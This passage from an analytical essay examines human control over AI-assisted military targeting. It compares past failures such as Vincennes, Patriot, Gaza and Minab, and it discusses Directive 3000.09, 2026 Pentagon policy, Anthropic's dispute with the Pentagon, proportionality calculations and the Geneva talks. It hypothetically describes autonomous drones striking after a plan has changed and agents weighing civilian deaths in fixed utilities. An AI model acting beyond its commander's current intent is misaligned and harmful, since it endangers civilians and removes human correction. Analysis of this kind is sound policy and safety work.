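These cases involve failures of several kinds:

| | Machine | People at the time | Rules and preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes* | Reassigned a track number; no altitude on the large screens | Reported a climbing plane as descending and did not check | Treated an unidentified aircraft as hostile |
| Patriot | Failed to identify friendly aircraft | Had lost some of the skills for tracking aircraft | Largely automatic protocol for a different kind of war |
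| Gaza | Reported errors in scores and in estimates of bystanders | Sometimes attacked without corroboration | Required less evidence and accepted more civilian deaths |
| Minab | Recommended a site on the basis of an outdated entry | Expected the software to catch stale data | Unconnected databases, a compressed schedule and fewer checks |

In every case, decisions people made long before the strike contributed to the harm, but the machines' own performance varied. Aegis measured the airliner correctly, while the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft in Iraq failed. In Minab, Maven may have worked as designed if its job was only to rank the entries it received, but it failed if users could reasonably expect it to check them.

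Human approval didn't prevent the deaths on Flight 655 or in Minab. Rogers turned the firing key himself, and commanders retained the final decision in Iran. In both cases, the person who decided depended on information that others had passed along unchecked. This fits witnesses' warning to Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

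An autonomous agent would not necessarily have done better. Given the same outdated entry for the school and permission to strike anything on the target list, an agent would also have attacked the school. An agent on the *Vincennes* that used the measured altitude would have avoided one of the crew's mistakes, but it would still have shot down the airliner if its designers had told it to fire on any unidentified aircraft that kept approaching and ignored warnings.

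### Why the causes are hard to separate

Secrecy is the most obvious obstacle. Nadibaidze and colleagues note that without privileged access, it is difficult to identify what precise role a decision support system played in a particular use of force. People with access often have their own interests to protect. A company may blame the data, an army may blame individual mistakes, and an official who opposed staff cuts may emphasize those cuts.

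Even full access to the records would not show what would have happened without the software. In Gaza, the army produced targets faster, required less corroboration and accepted more civilian deaths during the same war. Before the attack on Iran, the Pentagon expanded its use of Maven, cut the teams that prevent civilian harm and shortened the schedule. Because these changes happened together, the death toll in either case can't show how much each one contributed.

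The result also depends on whether one measures the error rate or the number of errors. Suppose an army without the software attacks 1,000 targets and two turn out to be civilian. With the software it attacks 13,000, and ten turn out to be civilian. The error rate falls from 0.2 percent to about 0.08 percent, but the army hits five times as many civilian sites. The IDF's claim that its tools make targeting more accurate is therefore compatible with Feldstein's claim, in the Post's investigation, that faster targeting leads to more deaths.

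Well-known cases are also a poor sample, because journalists and inquiries investigate disasters, while errors that a reviewer catches in time rarely become public. Of the four records, only the Patriot record includes public totals for both successes and failures, so it allows an estimate of the error rate. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that a military that doesn't assess the effects of its operations can't know whether its AI tools are making things better or worse.

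An army could learn more by testing two groups of analysts, one with the software and one without, on old target files, including some for sites whose true use it has since confirmed. It could then compare how many wrong sites each group approved and how long each took. The army could also keep a log of what reviewers see and do during real operations, like the *Vincennes* tapes. For Minab, such a log could show whether anyone opened a recent satellite image of the school before approving the strike.

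## What law and government policy require of the human decision

Suppose a drone finds what looks like an enemy rocket launcher beside a farmhouse, within range of the southern crossing. Rules that governments wrote before the battle partly determine who must decide whether to destroy it. The best-known example is the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version.

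### Directive 3000.09

The directive classifies weapons by whether an operator or the weapon selects the target. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It still counts as autonomous if an operator can stop it, so the category covers weapons with a human on the loop or out of the loop. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Its software may still find, track and rank targets, point them out to the operator and time the shot.

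Under the US definitions, a missile is semi-autonomous if an officer picks out a particular launcher and fires the missile to home in on it. A drone sent to destroy any launchers it finds within ten kilometers is autonomous, because a type of target doesn't count as a specific group. According to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026), many drones in the war in Ukraine have AI that takes control for the last 500 meters. Under the same definitions, these drones are semi-autonomous if an operator has already chosen the target.

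The design of both kinds of weapon must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the Pentagon had missed a chance to clear up ambiguities in the 2012 text. CNAS (2023) notes that the phrase on human judgment is unchanged and has been central to the American position in talks at the United Nations. A flexible standard is useful because intercepting a missile and bombing a building call for different amounts of judgment, but it also makes it hard to show that any particular weapon fails to meet it.

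The phrase doesn't require a human in the loop, because the same directive includes a process for approving autonomous weapons. Three senior officials must approve a weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. Among other things, they verify that it can stay within the area and time the commander intended, and that it will break off or ask the operator if it can't. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for urgent military need. The human judgment may therefore come hours before the shot, when somebody chooses the area, time limit and type of target and so approves what decision theory calls a policy, instead of an individual action.

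Some autonomous weapons don't need the senior review. The main exemption is for supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks and that target objects, not people. The Patriot batteries that fired on friendly aircraft in 2003 were used for much the same kind of defense. Exempt weapons still have to pass realistic testing and a legal review.

Software that only recommends targets is largely outside the directive, which doesn't apply to systems that aren't weapons. The directive covers a target-ranking function that is part of a weapon, but generally not one that runs on a computer at headquarters. Even if the Pentagon counted the headquarters software as part of a weapon, that weapon would be semi-autonomous as long as an operator selected the targets, so it wouldn't need senior review. This would be true whether the operator studied a target for 20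 seconds or an hour before approving it.

Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover unarmed vehicles either. An agent that sends bridging units to the wrong site could cause more deaths in a battalion than a faulty missile, but the directive wouldn't require anyone to review the agent.

### What changed in 2026

The Pentagon's AI strategy became much more ambitious in 2026. In a January memo, it announced that it would become an "'AI-first' warfighting force", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). In April, it revised its targeting doctrine without telling the public. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the new text describes current practice as having a human in the loop and anticipates a move to humans on the loop, where AI initiates actions and people monitor them. The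 text also states that future wars may require "completely autonomous systems", but it warns against relying too heavily on AI and keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". This doesn't contradict the doctrine, which is about the future, but how much the statement covers depends on which decisions count as critical.

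On June 5, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The deadline was September 3, but the Pentagon had not released a new version by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), and the 2023 version remains the latest public one. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating the directive's definitions because people can't agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

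Decision support falls under softer guidance. In 2021, the Pentagon set out six tenets for responsible AI, which include oversight and monitoring. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, asked officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects how they applied the tenets. The ten included tools for identifying targets and for improving tactical decisions. Four officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system in use. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told KJZZ that the tenets were issued only in a memo, not in a department instruction. Ten projects are too few to estimate how common these gaps are, and some were at an early stage.

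Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also wants to create an Autonomous Warfare Command. In a September 30 memo, he ordered the department to prepare for it by October 1, 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command's planners have since received nearer deadlines. The command is still a proposal. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president can create it without a new law, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander, and the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may require legislation.

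A new command would not by itself change who must approve an autonomous weapon, but it could greatly increase the number of weapons awaiting approval. Senior officials with dozens of weapons to review each year may become as rushed as an operator reviewing dozens of targets an hour.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A supplier can also try to limit military use through its contract. Anthropic, which supplies AI tools to the Pentagon's classified networks, wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans. Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. According to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), Trump tried to bar the whole federal government from using Claude. Hegseth wanted Anthropic designated a supply chain risk,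 a category meant to keep foreign adversaries from sabotaging national security systems. Hoodline's *Trump Fast Tracks Military AI Vows It Will Not Trample Rights* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had sued and a judge had temporarily blocked the designation.

The dispute had practical consequences because "any lawful use" would include autonomous weapons, which Directive 3000.09 permits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that the technology isn't yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He also argues that humans should make the final decision to use force, which is a stricter requirement than the directive's.

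The best argument for the Pentagon's position is that commanders answer to an elected government and suppliers don't, so a company that can withdraw a system in the middle of a war has a veto that voters never gave it. Trump's June memo adopts this view. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memo's principles. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring interprets this as an order to drop AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026).

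Testing could settle part of this dispute, but not who has the right to refuse. Whether a model is reliable enough depends on how often it makes errors and how much harm they do, and the Pentagon and Anthropic could both measure the error rate on realistic cases.

### What the law requires of those who plan an attack

The law of armed conflict, also known as international humanitarian law, applies to a strike whatever software the attacker uses. Under the principle of distinction, attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives, so the launcher is a lawful target and the farmhouse is not. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The rule on precautions requires planners to do everything feasible to verify the target and to avoid or reduce harm to civilians, for example by choosing a smaller weapon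 or a different time.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* that people must make these judgments, mainly because the law places obligations on people. Only a person can comply with a legal duty or answer for breaking it, and nobody can transfer that responsibility to a computer program. The ICRC also thinks the judgments depend on context and values, so a technical indicator can't replace them. It accepts that software can inform a decision and may even help protect civilians. But planners have to assess information from all available sources, and the ICRC thinks one program's output is unlikely to be enough.

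This argument supports making somebody responsible more strongly than it supports making somebody approve every shot. A commander who sends out a drone to hunt launchers has also made a legal judgment, about a whole class of possible strikes. Whether that judgment is acceptable depends on how well the commander could foresee the circumstances of each strike. Those circumstances are difficult to foresee among farmhouses, because the number of people at home changes by the hour.

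The law doesn't set an acceptable error rate either. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) cites reports, which Israel disputes, that Israel's Lavender system was wrong about 10 percent of the time. It argues that an army using such a system breaks the law because it accepts the virtual certainty of attacking people it isn't allowed to attack. As it stands, this argument would also make any large campaign illegal, because some mistake is virtually certain. With an error rate of one in a thousand, an army that attacks 5,000 targets has a 99 percent chance of at least one error. A better legal test is whether the attacker could feasibly have checked more, which is much more likely at an error rate of 10 percent than at one in a thousand.

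### Proportionality has no exchange rate

A proportionality judgment resembles an expected-utility calculation in that it depends on the harm and advantage the attacker could expect beforehand, not on how the strike turned out. But the law doesn't specify how much advantage justifies how much harm.

Suppose destroying the launcher is worth 40 points to the operation, and the vehicle is a launcher with probability 0.9. The expected advantage is then 36. Striking now would kill two civilians on average. If the family usually leaves the house within two hours, waiting would reduce that to 0.2, but there is a one in four chance that the launcher will have gone. Let *k* be the number of points that one civilian death takes away:

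- Strike now: 36 − 2*k*
- Wait two hours: 0.75 × 36 − 0.2*k* = 27 − 0.2*k*
- Don't strike: 0

Striking now is better than not striking if *k* is below 18, but better than waiting only if *k* is below 5. A program that checked only whether the advantage of an immediate strike outweighed the harm would approve the strike at a *k* of 10, although waiting scores 25 points and striking now scores 16. Precautions therefore require planners to compare alternatives, because a yes-or-no check of a single plan can miss the one that would have spared the family.

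No treaty states whether *k* should be 3, 10 or 100. The formula is only one way to interpret the rule. "Excessive" might mean that harm outweighs advantage, or that it does so by a wide margin. The rule also does not require a tenth death to count the same as the first.

Whoever writes an agent's utilities has to decide beforehand how to weigh civilian deaths against military advantage. If each death has a fixed weight, a valuable enough target can justify a great many deaths. If that weight, *k*, is 10, a target worth 90 would justify up to nine. A fixed cap, like the limits per strike that soldiers reported from Gaza, ignores the military advantage, so a cap of two permits two deaths for a launcher and also for a parked truck. Designers could combine the weight and the cap and have the agent ask a person about any case near the line between permitted and prohibited strikes, but they would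 still have to decide where that line falls.

The advantage also changes with the plan. The launcher is worth 40 because it threatens tomorrow's crossing. If headquarters cancels the crossing, the launcher may be worth only 10, and with *k* at 10 an immediate strike goes from a gain of 16 to a loss of 11. A decision support system can leave the choice of *k* to the commander and display the break-even values of 5 and 18. The commander then makes the legal judgment with the latest plan in mind, and lawyers can later examine what that judgment implied.

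### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members decide by consensus. More than 120 countries met in Geneva in November 2026. According to Mother Jones, nearly 100 of them had pushed for legally binding rules soon, and the International Committee of the Red Cross wanted negotiators to draft them within a year. Arms-producing countries, including the United States, Israel and Russia, objected. The participants agreed to spend two more years working out proposals for rules.

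The agreement doesn't settle whether the rules will be binding or how much human involvement they will require. IANS, citing the Washington Post, reports that the United States and Russia had already forced negotiators to remove several safeguards from the draft in September, including a requirement that humans review targets selected by AI. Because the talks are about autonomous weapons, even a strict treaty could leave out software that gives a person a list of targets.

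Hepworth and colleagues note that the experts in these talks have replaced the term "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The newer phrase is close to the American one and similarly flexible.

### Three standards and one strike

Supporters of meaningful human control over each use of force want a person to judge every strike in its actual circumstances. Their best argument is that the facts behind a legal judgment can change between the order and the shot, as they do at the farmhouse. People and machines also tend to fail in different ways. Amoroso and colleagues describe the human as a fail-safe who can catch perceptual errors that a person would rarely make, such as mistaking a decoy for a launcher because of a pattern on its surface. Human control also lets investigators identify somebody who decided on a wrongful strike.

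Amoroso and colleagues want to extend this control to decision support. A person always makes the final decision there, but may have neither the time nor the information to disagree. Arthur Holland Michel, who wrote the ICRC-commissioned report, points out that software can merge many steps of analysis into one output, leaving the user little to decide except whether to trust it.

Career incentives also make it harder to disagree with the machine. An officer who wrongly overrides it takes the blame, while one who wrongly accepts its advice can blame the machine. If wrongly overriding is ten times as bad for the officer's career as wrongly accepting, a self-interested officer will override only when at least 91 percent sure that the machine is wrong. Training alone won't fix this, so Amoroso and colleagues also call for clearly assigned responsibility and for interfaces designed around the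 user. They would like a treaty to require all these measures, or national military manuals if there is no treaty.

With enough staff, such checks can be done in time for targets prepared in advance, although the usual objection is that they take too long. If an independent check takes ten minutes, 1,000 targets need about 167 hours of work, which 21 officers can do in an eight-hour shift. Finding time for a check is harder when the target is a launcher that is about to move.

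Nuclear early warning is the hardest case, because a missile typically arrives less than 30 minutes after launch. Amoroso and colleagues doubt that faster detection by AI would give leaders more time, since somebody has to verify the warning. But existing warnings also need verification, so their argument works only if an AI's warning takes enough extra time to verify to use up the time saved by faster detection. For example, if the warning arrives four minutes earlier but takes six minutes longer to verify, leaders have two minutes less to decide.

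Hepworth and colleagues defend a third standard, meaningful human command, in which the commander sets the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and the machine carries out the details. They object that meaningful human control assumes machines with little autonomy and has people manage them too closely. Armies have used mission command with human subordinates since the Prussians introduced it about 150 years ago. Under mission command, a lieutenant out of radio contact may attack a launcher without asking permission. An order to a machine can also state how long to wait for civilians to leave, an instruction a frightened lieutenant might forget.

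But a lieutenant is also bound by the law of war and can go to prison for breaking it. A commander who delegates to a machine instead of a lieutenant loses a second person's judgment of whether the attack is lawful, and has only the judgment he or she made beforehand. Hepworth and colleagues themselves find that several principles of mission command apply to machines only in some contexts.

The launcher shows where the three standards differ. Suppose that under the third, the commander has ordered a drone to destroy launchers in the area, waiting up to two hours if that would spare civilians:

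| What happens | Control of each strike | Control extended to decision support | Command by intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drone sees the family at home | The officer can wait | The officer can wait | The drone waits |
| The database wrongly lists the house as empty, and nobody is outside | The officer may approve the strike | The officer has time to check a second source and may find the error | The drone strikes |
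| The enemy jams the radio | No strike, and the launcher may fire on the bridge | The same | The drone strikes within its limits |
| Headquarters cancels the crossing | The officer can call off the strike | The same | The drone strikes unless the news reaches it |

Command by intent works best when the radio fails but the order covers everything that matters, and worst when the facts or the plan have changed since the commander gave the order. A shorter time limit reduces the risk of such a change. If headquarters has a 2 percent chance of canceling the crossing in any given hour, there is a 22 percent chance that it will cancel while a 12-hour order is still valid, and a 4 percent chance with a two-hour order. Directive 3000.09 requires an autonomous weapon to keep to the time the commander intended, but lets the commander decide how long that is.
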